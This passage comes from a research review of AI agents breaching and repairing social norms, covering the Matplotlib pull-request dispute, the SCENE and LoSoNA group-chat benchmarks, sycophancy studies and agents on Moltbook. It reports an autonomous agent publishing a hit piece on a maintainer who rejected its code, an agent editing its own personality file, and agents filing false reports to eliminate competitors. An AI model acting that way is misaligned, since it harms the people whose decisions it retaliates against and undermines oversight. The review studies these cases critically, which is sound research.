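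Members learned about the AI authorship, the false biographies, the profiling and the lack of consent all at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to their anger. The moderators had no complaint about an OpenAI study that used a downloaded copy of the forum, and 404 Media quotes them as saying they had helped more than a dozen research teams, so they didn't object to research in general or to the study of AI persuasion. They did complain that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics commission. But they said that even a properly designed study conducted in this way would be unethical, so the lapse in review wasn't their main complaint.

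Other researchers have studied AI persuasion with people who agreed to take part. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent but did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Participants in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also consented, and were told afterwards who or what the persuader had been. A study can therefore hide which partner is the AI and still enroll only people who have agreed to take part. The Zurich researchers could answer that people who know they are in an experiment may argue differently from people using Reddit as usual. That is a real limitation, but it doesn't settle who may decide that the knowledge is worth the intrusion. Gouldner's complaint that Garfinkel used people without their consent applies fully here.

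Most of this evidence comes from a few of the forum's volunteer moderators. They called the forum "a decidedly human space" on behalf of its 3.8 million members, some of whom may not have minded the AI comments. Outsiders objected too. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, called the comments "grade A slop", meaning AI text that nobody had asked for. Finding out which part of the affair bothered members most would take a survey.

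### A rejected contribution and a public attack

In the Matplotlib dispute, the agent acted in public, but nobody knew who was running it. Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and volunteers do much of the maintenance. Anyone can propose a change to the code by opening a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or closes.

On 10 February 2026, an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun to open a pull request to Matplotlib. It proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent wherever this was safe. A cached copy of the request, Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, reports speed gains of 24% and 36%. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that work with little supervision, and had chosen a task labelled "good first issue". The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the request.

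The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, report that the post named Shambaugh in its title and accused him of insecurity and of protecting his own little fiefdom. In a second post, *Two Hours of War*, crabby-rathbun (2026) listed next steps that included watching whether Shambaugh backed down, perhaps appealing to the other maintainers, and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

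Each side treated the other as the offender. In its posts, the agent presented the closure as the breach, arguing that open source is about the quality of the code, not the identity of the contributor. Its attack on Shambaugh was therefore a sanction, and a harsh one, because anyone who searched for his name could find it.

Shambaugh replied on the pull request that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice over a closed request was inappropriate whether or not any written policy said so, and that a contributor who disagreed should first have asked for an explanation. A breach is unlikely to produce a plainer statement of a tacit norm. He also asked AI agents not to lobby the project about its AI policy, and said that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. He said such an attack would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he at first treated the agent more leniently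 than he would have treated a person, to see how an unprecedented situation developed.

The agent later published an apology. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and his follow-up posts, the pull request, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity. Shambaugh and others had already objected, so the agent did not initiate this repair. Its operator had also told it to "act more professional", though it isn't clear whether this came before the apology. The attack stayed online, so the apology is poor evidence that the agent had understood the objection. The lack of further attacks is slightly better evidence, but nobody knows whether the agent was similarly provoked again.

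Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where people had linked directly to the agent's post, and less often where they had linked to his own account of events or to the full discussion. Like the noughts-and-crosses players, people reacted according to what they thought was happening: some saw a contributor rejected for being an AI, while others saw a volunteer harassed for doing a routine job.

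### Rules that followed the breach

Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself. He had spent longer describing and benchmarking it than the change itself would have taken, because he wanted to give a beginner a small but real task and some help with it. He wrote that this kind of teaching "is wasted on ephemeral AI agents". An agent that judged the task only by the code would see an unfinished job and no reason to leave it alone.

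The maintainers later decided the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have merged the change anyway. A reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human beginner would also have resented the wasted effort, and that rejecting the code on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. Another reader replied that a person could at least have learned from the feedback. The first reader has a point about tact, but the reply explains why the maintainers cared who did the work.

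In November 2025, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* described these issues as suited to new contributors, without saying that AI-generated solutions were unwelcome. The rules became more specific from version to version:

| Version of the rules | AI-written comments | Bots and agents | Beginners' issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | "Be wary" of posting them | Not mentioned | Suited to new contributors |
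| November 2025 | Forbidden | Not mentioned | Suited to new contributors |
| 23 February 2026, as quoted by another project | Forbidden | Forbidden, with possible bans and reports to GitHub | Not part of the quotation |
| June 2026 | Translation and proofreading allowed | May not open issues or pull requests, or comment | AI-generated pull requests closed |

The February wording comes from Golin (2026), who proposed that NuttX, an open-source operating system, adopt Matplotlib's policy. Manita and Amari say that Shambaugh closed the pull request under a standing ban on autonomous agents, while Shambaugh refers to a general policy of requiring a human in the loop. Matplotlib added the ban to its guide between November and 23 February, either before the pull request or in the two weeks after it. If the ban was added afterwards, the maintainers enforced the norm before writing it down in that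 form.

The order of events is clearer at SymPy, a mathematics library where the same agent had also opened a pull request. Manita and Amari recount that someone pointed out on the project's mailing list that its AI policy was written on the assumption that a responsible human was behind every contribution, and that "in the agent case no human will be held accountable". This assumption was a background expectancy on which the written rule depended. Manita proposed an amendment to the policy on 13 February. SymPy closed the proposal without adopting it, and the question was still open in May.

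Other projects responded too. A small one called Amsterdam required all participation to be "human-directed and accountable", in a change titled *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*. The developer behind jmason.ie (2026) asked where people had got the idea that a project must accept every contribution. Maintainers presumably hadn't thought they needed to say that projects can refuse contributions.

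Open-source developers disagreed about whether agents should submit code. When Golin called for the vote at NuttX, another developer called agent submissions "a next natural step" and wanted the rule to target only low-value ones. Golin replied that agent submissions without a human in the loop were slop. In line with Golin's view, NumPy's *AI Policy* bars agents from submitting code on their own, but the NuttX exchange shows that one project's reaction cannot represent open source as a whole.

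### The operator's part

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies and given the agent very little guidance. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator typically replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The Decoder reports that the operator apologized to Shambaugh, who thought the apology half-hearted.

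Shambaugh also published the file that defined the agent's personality, known as its soul document. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to have strong opinions and not let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of its lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. He cited the long unbroken run of activity, the speed of the research and the factual errors typical of AI-generated text as evidence of autonomy. Punctuation is further evidence, since the operator's statement used curly apostrophes and the agent's posts used straight ones. But nobody can verify an anonymous account, and the operator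 left the agent running for days after the attack. Shambaugh's figures are a careful personal judgement made without access to the agent's logs.

He argues that the answer matters little to potential victims, because personalised harassment now takes little effort either way. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what norms the agent enforces. If the operator dictated the attack, it shows only how one person reacted to a rejection. If the agent acted alone, it had instructions not to back down and ran on a mixture of models that nobody outside can identify, so the attack would be evidence about that configuration but only weak evidence about language models in general.

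### What unplanned breaches add and what they lack

People in both cases had something to lose. Shambaugh's reputation was at stake, the Zurich investigator received a formal warning, and the forum's members had confided in strangers who did not exist. Their reactions are therefore more convincing than the choices of a participant in a laboratory game who will never meet the other players again. The reactions also went on for months, whereas a laboratory session would have ended long before Matplotlib rewrote its guide. An ethics committee would hardly have approved an experiment in which an agent attacks a named volunteer.

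Neither case had a human baseline. Nobody knows how r/changemyview would have reacted if a team of people had invented the same life stories and studied the same posting histories. For Matplotlib, the only evidence is Shambaugh's remark that he would normally ban someone for such an attack, but the Athens metro study showed that people don't always do what they predict. There was also no compliant control, such as an agent that politely asked why its request had been closed. The maintainers might have objected to that agent too, since it would still have taken a beginner's task.

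Publicity can also distort the record. Ars Technica published an article on the Matplotlib dispute that attributed AI-fabricated quotations to Shambaugh, and later withdrew it. Some readers will have judged his conduct by those quotations.

The cases also don't show how common such violations are. Manita and Amari cite more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed on the internet, but nobody has counted how many agents have had code rejected and moved on. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) comes closer with a sample of 600 rejected pull requests from coding agents. It classifies why the requests failed but doesn't record how the agents responded, so it can't show how rare an attack like the one on Shambaugh is. It does show how people often respond to an agent's work when there is no scandal. In the most common pattern, which accounted for 228 of the 600 cases, reviewers abandoned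 the request. Some of them may have objected to agents as strongly as Shambaugh did, while others may just have been busy.

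## Group chats in which an AI agent breaks a hidden norm and is corrected

The agent that attacked a Matplotlib volunteer apologised within days, but nobody saw it handle another rejection, so nobody knows whether it had learned anything. In a simulated group chat, researchers can have an agent corrected and then watch how it behaves. SCENE, the group-chat benchmark from May 2026, does this thousands of times. Some models back down far more often than others after a rebuke, but it is harder to tell whether they have worked out the group's rule or just give way to anyone who complains.

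### How SCENE sets up a breach

Jacniacki and Bilski build each scenario from five choices, which they write as a tuple:

*τ* = (*e*, *n*, *ℓ*, *s*, *p*)

- The event *e* is what the chat is about, such as exam results, a software bug or plans for a trip. There are 13 events.
- The norm *n* is the hidden rule. The 14 norms form seven opposing pairs. For example, one group meets bad news with dark jokes and another with sympathy.
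- The elicitor *ℓ* is whatever prompts the agent to act. Someone may ask it a question by name, or confidently say something that the agent knows to be false. There are seven of these.
- The sanction *s* is how the others respond to a breach. They may add disapproving emoji, ignore the message, make an oblique remark, call out the breach directly, change the subject or mockingly imitate the agent.
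- The precedent *p* is either present or absent. If it is present, the agent is supposed to see another member break the norm and suffer for it before its own first move.

Multiplying these options gives 15,288 combinations. Jacniacki and Bilski report 21,952 after removing the implausible ones, which is more than the original total, so the published lists may differ from the ones they used.

A language model writes each scenario in two steps. It first invents the setting and characters without being shown the norm, so that nothing the agent reads can hint at it. It then writes private instructions for three or four "scripted personas", the other members of the chat. A language model plays each persona and improvises its lines. The personas follow the norm and sanction breaches, but never state it.

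The agent under test knows only who is in the chat and what they have said. Each time another member does something, the agent can write a message, add an emoji or stay silent. An episode lasts at most eight turns, and each turn can include several messages.

### Scoring an episode

Afterwards an LLM judge, which knows the norm, marks four kinds of event in the transcript: demonstrations of the norm by the personas, breaches by the agent, sanctions and repairs. The first score is the repair rate:

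repair rate = (sanctions followed by a repair within one to three turns) ÷ (all sanctions)

The other score concerns adaptation. Let *X* be the number of demonstrations before the agent's first breach, and let

*Y* = (breaches after the first one) ÷ (all the agent's actions after the first breach)

*Y* is 0 if an agent never breaks the norm again after its first violation, and 1 if everything it does after that violation breaks the norm.

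In an invented gardening chat, members acknowledge a useful link with an emoji and nothing more. Three members do this before the agent joins in, so *X* = 3. The agent then thanks someone for a link in a full paragraph, which is its first breach. A member mocks the paragraph, and in the next turn the agent answers another link with a thumbs-up. Later it writes a second paragraph of thanks, and someone tells it an emoji would do. The agent ignores this and sends two messages about slugs, which count as neither breaches nor repairs. One of the two sanctions led to a repair, so the repair rate is 1/2. The agent acted four times after its first breach, and one of those actions was another breach, so *Y* = 1/4.

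A single episode can't show adaptation, because nobody knows what *Y* would have been with fewer demonstrations. Jacniacki and Bilski therefore compare *X* and *Y* across all the episodes in which a model broke the norm at least once. They use Spearman's *ρ*, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that models that had seen more demonstrations tended to commit fewer further breaches.

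### What the six models did

Jacniacki and Bilski drew 200 combinations and ran each five times, which made 1,000 episodes for each of six models.

| Model | Sanctioned episodes with a repair | Correlation between demonstrations and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
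| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

The percentages in the middle column are based on counts of episodes, whereas the formula gives each episode a fraction. Jacniacki and Bilski don't explain how they counted an episode like the one in the gardening chat, which had two sanctions and one repair.

Claude Opus 4.7 received a sanction in 547 of its episodes and Mistral Medium 3.1 in 573. The personas sanctioned nearly every agent that broke a norm, so the best and worst models must have broken norms about equally often, but they differed in what they did afterwards.

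Only the top two models have correlations that are clearly different from zero, and both are modest. These correlations may also overstate how much the agents learned. An agent that first slips late in an episode has usually seen more demonstrations by then, but it may have slipped late because its ordinary style happened to suit the norm, in which case it would seldom slip again whatever it had seen. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should have produced a correlation in the other four models too. The measure also leaves out every episode without a breach, so it misses the best possible outcome, in which the agent learns the norm just by watching.

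Models repaired a norm violation most often after a direct callout (80.4%) and least often after mockery (61.4%). Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often fail to recognise irony as criticism.

Comparing groups with opposing norms revealed some strong habits in the models. They complied 99.3% of the time when the group used informal address but only 64.3% when it used titles and surnames, and all six models complied more often with informal address. They also complied more often in groups that expected a written reply than in groups that expected only an emoji (97.1% against 82.6%), and more often where members gave full answers than where they gave short ones (91.3% against 81.7%). Nobody had told the models to be chatty and informal in these groups. These defaults are useful to know before letting an agent into a chat, but SCENE doesn't test whether an agent that uses first names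 would object to someone who didn't.

### A repair that was longer than the breach

One sample episode, which Jacniacki and Bilski present as a clear case of breach and repair, shows how much depends on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 plays Julian, an engineer in a work chat about a sudden rise in server errors. The hidden norm is that members answer a simple factual question in one word or one line, and the assigned sanction is to ignore anyone who breaks it.

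Priya, a colleague, asks whether the test server is passing the address checks. Julian replies that it won't catch the fault, because the checks don't cover Irish postcodes with an optional space. The judge marks this reply as a breach. Marisol, another colleague, then says she will run the mobile tests to confirm, and the judge marks her message as a sanction because she has moved on from Julian's long answer. Julian then states the root cause of the errors, with an example of the two postcode formats. The judge marks this message as a repair and calls it concise.

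The repair is longer than the breach. It also doesn't answer a question, so the norm about answering questions hardly applies to it. Marisol's "sanction" could just as well be a colleague acting on what Julian had told her. An engineer who had noticed no disapproval might have written the same next message. Yet the episode has perfect scores, with a repair rate of 1 and a *Y* of 0.

Another sample is more convincing. Llama 3.3-70B, helping friends plan a trip, kept sending long messages about board games and the holiday cabin's kitchen, although the friends preferred short answers. The judge counted four sanctions and no repairs. Ignoring someone is also the hardest of the six sanctions to recognise, and a judge is less likely to make a mistake when a persona openly complains. But in one example the judge counted an ordinary exchange as a sanction and a repair, so it is unclear how often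 it would find a "repair" if nobody had objected.

### Taking the correction out

A month later, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) removed the sanction in *LoSoNA*. They reasoned that if a conversation continues after a breach, the result depends partly on whether a persona notices, how strongly it reacts and whether it gives the agent another chance. The agent therefore reads a finished transcript of about 27 messages, in which the other participants demonstrate a norm two or three times, and writes one reply to the last message. An LLM judge decides whether the reply follows the norm. Each model answers each scenario three times and passes it if at least two replies comply.

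In one scenario, members of a software team answer basic questions only by pointing to a document. Someone then asks which category in the personnel system covers the education stipend. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by saying that the staff wiki explained it. Qwen2.5-72B named a category and failed, although that would be the more helpful reply in most offices.

Winiarek and colleagues chose the 38 scenarios to go against what models do by default. They gave an earlier Gemini model a version of each candidate without the demonstrations and threw the scenario out if the reply already followed the norm. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model would break most norms in a real group.

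Winiarek and colleagues tried four prompts with eight models:

1. The naive prompt only asked the model to write its next message.
2. The elicitor-only prompt told it to reply to the latest message and use the rest as background.
3. The style prompt drew its attention to the group's tone, relationships and habits.
4. The norm-informed prompt said that the chat might contain a repeated local pattern or norm.

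On average, models passed 33.2% of scenarios with the naive prompt, 32.6% with the elicitor-only prompt and 32.2% with the style prompt. With the norm-informed prompt they passed 46.1%, but most of this rise came from two models:

| Model | Naive prompt | Norm-informed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
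| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

The other six models together rose only from about 30% to 34%. With 38 scenarios, each scenario counts for 2.6 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The hint didn't name the norm, so Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 must have been able to find it in the transcript. Without the hint, they usually replied as if they were talking to a stranger. When Winiarek and colleagues told models during development to find similar earlier messages and copy the responses, scores were close to perfect. The models seem to have less trouble spotting a pattern than realising that it applies to them.

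The scores may be somewhat low, because the judge was stricter than the researchers. When the researchers checked 100 replies, they agreed with the judge on 85, but they counted 38 as compliant, while the judge counted only 29.

LoSoNA gives every model the same conversation, and nobody in it criticises the model, so a model can't pass by giving way to criticism. But LoSoNA would fail a newcomer who misses a convention and adjusts at the first sign of disapproval, even though such a newcomer gets on well in most groups. SCENE can detect this ability to adjust, but each model's messages in SCENE change what the personas do next, so no two models face quite the same test.

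The benchmark *NormGym* (November 2026) suggests that models depend heavily on being corrected themselves. It records what each agent believes the norm to be throughout the interaction. Agents changed these beliefs mainly after their own violations and learned little from watching others. One agent saw 173 compliant moves that contradicted its belief, but revised it only after breaking the norm itself. The agents' beliefs eventually stopped improving, although they kept committing violations that could have taught them more.

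### Learning the norm or giving way

Because the personas in SCENE object only to breaches, SCENE can't distinguish an agent that understands what it did wrong from one that withdraws whatever anybody objects to. The second agent would have a perfect repair rate without ever learning a norm. SCENE lacks a control in which a persona objects to an act that complies with the norm, such as sending a bare emoji to a group that likes them.

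Suppose an agent backs down after 84% of sanctions for breaches and 80% of sanctions for compliant acts (both numbers are invented). Nearly all its repairs would then be deference. If it backed down after only 20% of sanctions for compliant acts, it would clearly be taking account of what it had done. Such trials would be easy to arrange because the groups have opposing norms, so a message that breaks one group's norm follows another's.

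The control is more complicated for norms than for arithmetic. A complaint can't make seven times eight equal 54, but it is evidence about how a group behaves, and on the view that norms consist of patterns of sanctioning, enough complaints would create the norm. A newcomer who stops using emoji after someone objects is therefore being sensible. For the control to work, the agent would need to have seen several members send emoji without objection before one person complained. It would then have a reason to ask what was wrong, or to carry on using emoji.

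Nobody has yet run this control in SCENE, but researchers have studied the same ambiguity in conversations about facts and moral questions. A test that counts only changed answers combines two behaviors that *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates: unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a correct answer though the user has given no new information, and rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving evidence.

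In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models' answers, whether right or wrong. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so most challenges to those answers were unjustified. Across all the questions, models apologised in 33% of their replies, but kept their original claim in 59% of those apologies. They apologised more often when the challenge was strongly worded (42.4%) than when it was mild (22.5%). SCENE counts an apology as a repair, so an agent could raise its repair rate by apologising without changing anything else.

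Two of the 14 models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3-70B, were also in SCENE. Qwen2.5-72B kept its original claim in at least nine out of ten of these challenges, but it backed down in about two thirds of the SCENE episodes in which it was sanctioned. Its repairs in SCENE therefore probably don't come from a general tendency to abandon what it has said. It may change its tone more easily than its claims.

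Newer models also vary greatly in how they respond to pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with one line of pushback and again with only that line deleted, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. When a user fairly confidently asserted the opposite moral verdict, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than without the line, while Claude Opus 5's rate hardly changed. SCENE would need a similar comparison, in which the breach draws no sanction, to show whether Julian's repair was a response to the sanction.

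Two models changed their arithmetic answers under pressure for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation in writing, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and when a user asserted the opposite answer, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A test that counted only how often the models backed down would make both look responsive to correction.

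Huang and Zhang also found that insults moved models less than civil challenges did. SCENE's models repaired least often after mockery. They may have recognised the hostility and been less inclined to yield to it, or the mockery may have given them less idea of what to change. The usual explanation, that they missed the irony, may therefore be wrong or incomplete.

An empty challenge can also lead a model to correct a wrong answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told four small models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When one of them, Qwen3-4B, had to reply within 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. SCENE told its agents to keep their messages short, which may have hidden some of what they could work out. Another of Lee's models, OLMo-2,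 opened 80% of its longer replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers. In *Not One Belief* (2026), however, empty challenges made correct answers wrong and did not fix wrong ones.

Moral questions are closer to group norms than arithmetic is, because they concern what people ought to do. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine older models that experts or most people favoured a given answer. On factual questions, the models followed this pressure more often when it favoured the right answer (40.2%) than the wrong one (31.8%). On moral questions, the rates were almost identical, at 36.8% and 37.1%.

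Kim and Flanigan conclude that models comply blindly on moral questions. But the models' first answers had matched the benchmark's moral labels only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing between two options would produce. A model whose own judgement is unrelated to the labels can hardly tell whether a nudge is toward the label or away from it, so we would expect it to follow both kinds at equal rates. An agent new to a chat would have the same problem, because it can resist a mistaken rebuke only if it already has some idea of the norm. A test that rebukes agents for complying with a norm would first have to check that they have some idea of it.

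None of this shows that Claude Opus 4.7 was merely deferring to complaints in SCENE. It later broke norms less often when it had seen more demonstrations, which we wouldn't expect from an agent that was only deferring. But the correlation is too weak to explain a repair rate of 84.3%, and some of those repairs may well have been politeness.

### People who always object

The personas in SCENE broke the norm themselves in only 2.1% of episodes, and the judge found at least one sanction in over 99% of the episodes in which the agent broke it. In the Athens metro, most passengers said nothing when someone broke a norm. An agent in a real chat would receive far fewer corrections than it does in SCENE, and some members might take its side.

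Any corrections the agent received would often be vague. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that people commonly enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, which don't tell the offender what the rule was. SCENE includes silence among its sanctions, but its episodes are too short for members to exclude someone by no longer inviting them to things.

Language models also simulate people unrealistically by default. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers dealing with an AI agent and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike in style. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to quietly change their approach where a real customer would push back. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite phrases in 39.2% of simulated users'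 turns, compared with 19.9% of real users' turns.

Models may make the opposite error when researchers ask them to predict how people will react to a breach. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) warns that asking a model how friends would react to something could lead a user to expect more anger and confrontation than the friends would show. The two findings are compatible, because playing a customer is a different task from predicting disapproval. SCENE avoids the first problem by instructing its personas to object, so they are unsuitable for finding out what real people would object to.

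Gemini 3 Flash wrote the scenarios, played the personas, judged the transcripts and checked whether each episode had gone to plan. Jacniacki and Bilski acknowledge that it may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belongs to the same family. Gemma, which did best of the other four models despite being much smaller than Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3-70B, also comes from Google. Models from one developer may produce and recognise similar kinds of rebuke and graceful retreat. Favouritism can't explain the whole ranking, since Claude Opus 4.7 came first, but it could have widened the gap between Google's models and those below them.

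The sanction the judge saw matched the one assigned to the scenario in only 71.6% of the episodes with a breach. For example, a persona told to ignore the agent might have made a sarcastic remark instead. These mismatches have little effect on the overall repair rates, because the agent nearly always received some sanction, but they matter more for the comparison between direct callouts and mockery, since some episodes may be in the wrong group. If the errors were random, the real difference is probably larger than the measured one (80.4% against 61.4%).

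Jacniacki and Bilski think, from spot checks, that most of the mismatches come from how the judge labels sanctions and that the personas usually did as they were told. If so, the judge's decisions about what counted as a breach or a repair may also be unreliable. The paper is also inconsistent about how it treated episodes in which the personas failed to play their part. According to the main text, a mismatched sanction did not exclude an episode from the scores, but according to the appendix, the headline figures leave out invalid episodes.

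## What AI agents do when other agents break norms

The personas in the simulated group chats had instructions to object whenever the agent broke a norm. Agents left to themselves don't have this role unless someone assigns it. An agent that sees another break a norm may object, report it, ignore it or break the norm too.

Several studies from 2026 recorded how AI agents react when other agents break norms. None of them measures how people react to an AI agent. The studies show which norms agents enforce, but an agent that objects to a breach doesn't necessarily hold the norm itself. It may be following an instruction to enforce someone else's rule, or copying the agents around it.

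### Criticism on a forum for agents

Moltbook is a forum where AI agents post and comment on one another's posts. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares five of its communities with five Reddit communities on similar subjects, such as philosophy. The Moltbook comments come from about three weeks in early 2026, just after the forum opened. The Reddit comments date from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them.

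The researchers looked for challenges, or replies that dispute an earlier comment's accuracy, evidence, meaning or manners. A program searched for phrases such as "source?", "that's wrong" and "disagree". It then searched the replies that followed for signs of a repair, such as "to clarify", "I meant" or "you're right". It found about 1,000 challenges on Moltbook and more than 700,000 on Reddit.

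| What followed a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody replied to it | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author came back | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| The exchange continued for several turns | 38.5% | 0.09% |
| The challenged author replied directly with a repair phrase | 2.6% | 0.0% |

The last row is low even for Reddit, partly because people often repair a claim without using any of the listed phrases. Zhang and colleagues had two LLM judges read 1,005 Moltbook episodes and 500 Reddit ones, and count any substantive response to the criticism as a repair, such as a clarification or new evidence. GPT-5.4 found repairs in 47.4% of the Reddit episodes and 2.4% of the Moltbook ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 22.2% and 1.5%. A trained human annotator read 55 of the Moltbook episodes and found repairs in four (7.3%), where the two judges had found three and two. The human check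 depends on this one reader, because the researchers discarded the labels of a second annotator who had misunderstood the task.

The list of challenges is less reliable than the list of repairs. When GPT-5.4 checked a sample, it classified 66% of the Reddit challenges as genuine but only 22% of the Moltbook ones. One reason may be that the phrases used to identify challenges also appear in replies that aren't objections. In an exchange that Zhang and colleagues present as a typical unanswered challenge, one agent praises an argument about information theory and values. Another answers that "it implies three things for ethical AI development", the first of which is to stop trying to compress values into clean rules. The word "stop" is on the list of phrases, but the reply reads more like an elaboration than an objection, and the first agent had nothing to repair. If every reply in the data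 went to a genuine challenge, the reply rate for genuine challenges would be about 89% on Reddit and 8% on Moltbook. The gap would still be large, but about elevenfold rather than thirtyfold.

The agents ignored other replies as consistently as they ignored criticism. On Reddit, authors came back more often after a challenge than after an ordinary reply at a similar point in the same thread, but only by 6.1 percentage points. Most of the difference between the two forums is therefore in how much conversation there is. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found the same lack of conversation across Moltbook as a whole, where 93.4% of 11.25 million comments replied to a post and not to another comment.

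Few challenged agents returned to the thread, but those that did often gave a substantive reply. Among 100 of the clearer Moltbook challenges, nine drew any further comment, and the challenged author wrote in eight of those nine threads. GPT-5.4 labeled five of the nine as containing a substantive repair. In another, the author dodged the criticism with a joke about a Unix error.

### Whether the agent saw the criticism

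A person who posts on Reddit may check for replies ten minutes later, but many Moltbook agents run on a timer. Willison quotes the forum's installation instructions, which tell an agent to check whether at least four hours have passed since its last visit and, if so, to fetch a file from the site and follow it. The agent reads nothing between visits, and if its software doesn't take it back to its old comments, it may never see criticism of them.

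Zhang and colleagues tested how much this could matter. They wrote five claims and a challenge to each, then had four models reply as the claim's author under ten different personalities. In some trials the model could read the challenge, and in others it learned only that a reply existed. Across 48,000 trials, being able to read the challenge made repair phrases more common in every model, by between 7 and 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 used one in 40.9% of its replies when it could read the challenge and in 7.8% when it couldn't. It used one in 7.3% of replies when shown an equally long comment on the same subject that disagreed with nothing, so extra text alone did not produce the effect. Notifying the model that someone had replied made repair phrases more common in three of the models and slightly less common in the fourth.

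As expected, a model concedes less when it hasn't been told what is wrong, but the experiment shows how much the software can distort a measurement. The same model, with the same norms, would look five times as willing to repair in one set-up as in the other. A missing repair may therefore reflect the software around a model, which may not have passed on the complaint, rather than the model's norms.

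However, the experiment doesn't fully explain what happened on Moltbook, because the model had to reply every time, whereas agents on the forum usually didn't come back. Nobody has established how often those agents saw the criticism and didn't reply.

It is also unclear how much of the behavior on the forum is the agents' own. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners may also prompt their agents directly. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats irregular posting as a sign of direct prompting, because an agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals. But *Form Without Function* (2026) reports irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents, along with gaps too short for a person to have prompted each action. The busiest agent acted 58,995 times, with a median gap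 of 0.012 seconds. Irregular timing may therefore mean that a person intervened or that a program was running in bursts.

Agents on Moltbook sometimes warned one another. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for instructional language such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found it in 18.4%. Comments on these posts were more likely than comments on other posts to contain cautions such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Manik and Wang call this norm enforcement, and some of it may be. But posts that give instructions are probably more often about software, where "risky" is an everyday word, and a keyword search can't distinguish a rebuke from a reply that agrees something is risky. It also can't show whether an agent warned others unprompted or because its owner had configured it to be careful about security.

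### Agents that can report one another

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave agents a formal way to penalise each other. Their agents marketed products on a simulated social network, competed as chatbots for users' votes, or fished a shared lake. Each prompt listed norms adapted from a real policy, such as Meta's advertising standards, and any agent could report another for violating them. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the run.

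Half of the agents in each simulation were meant to behave badly. The researchers made some by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing or fishing, and others by prompting a model to win at all costs. The trained agents broke more norms than agents trained on good advice and secure code. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, their reports were also false much more often. One agent wrote that it reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition", and another because a post about a JBL speaker might be taking its customers. Because a single report was enough to remove an agent, good agents disappeared from these two simulations almost as fast as bad ones.

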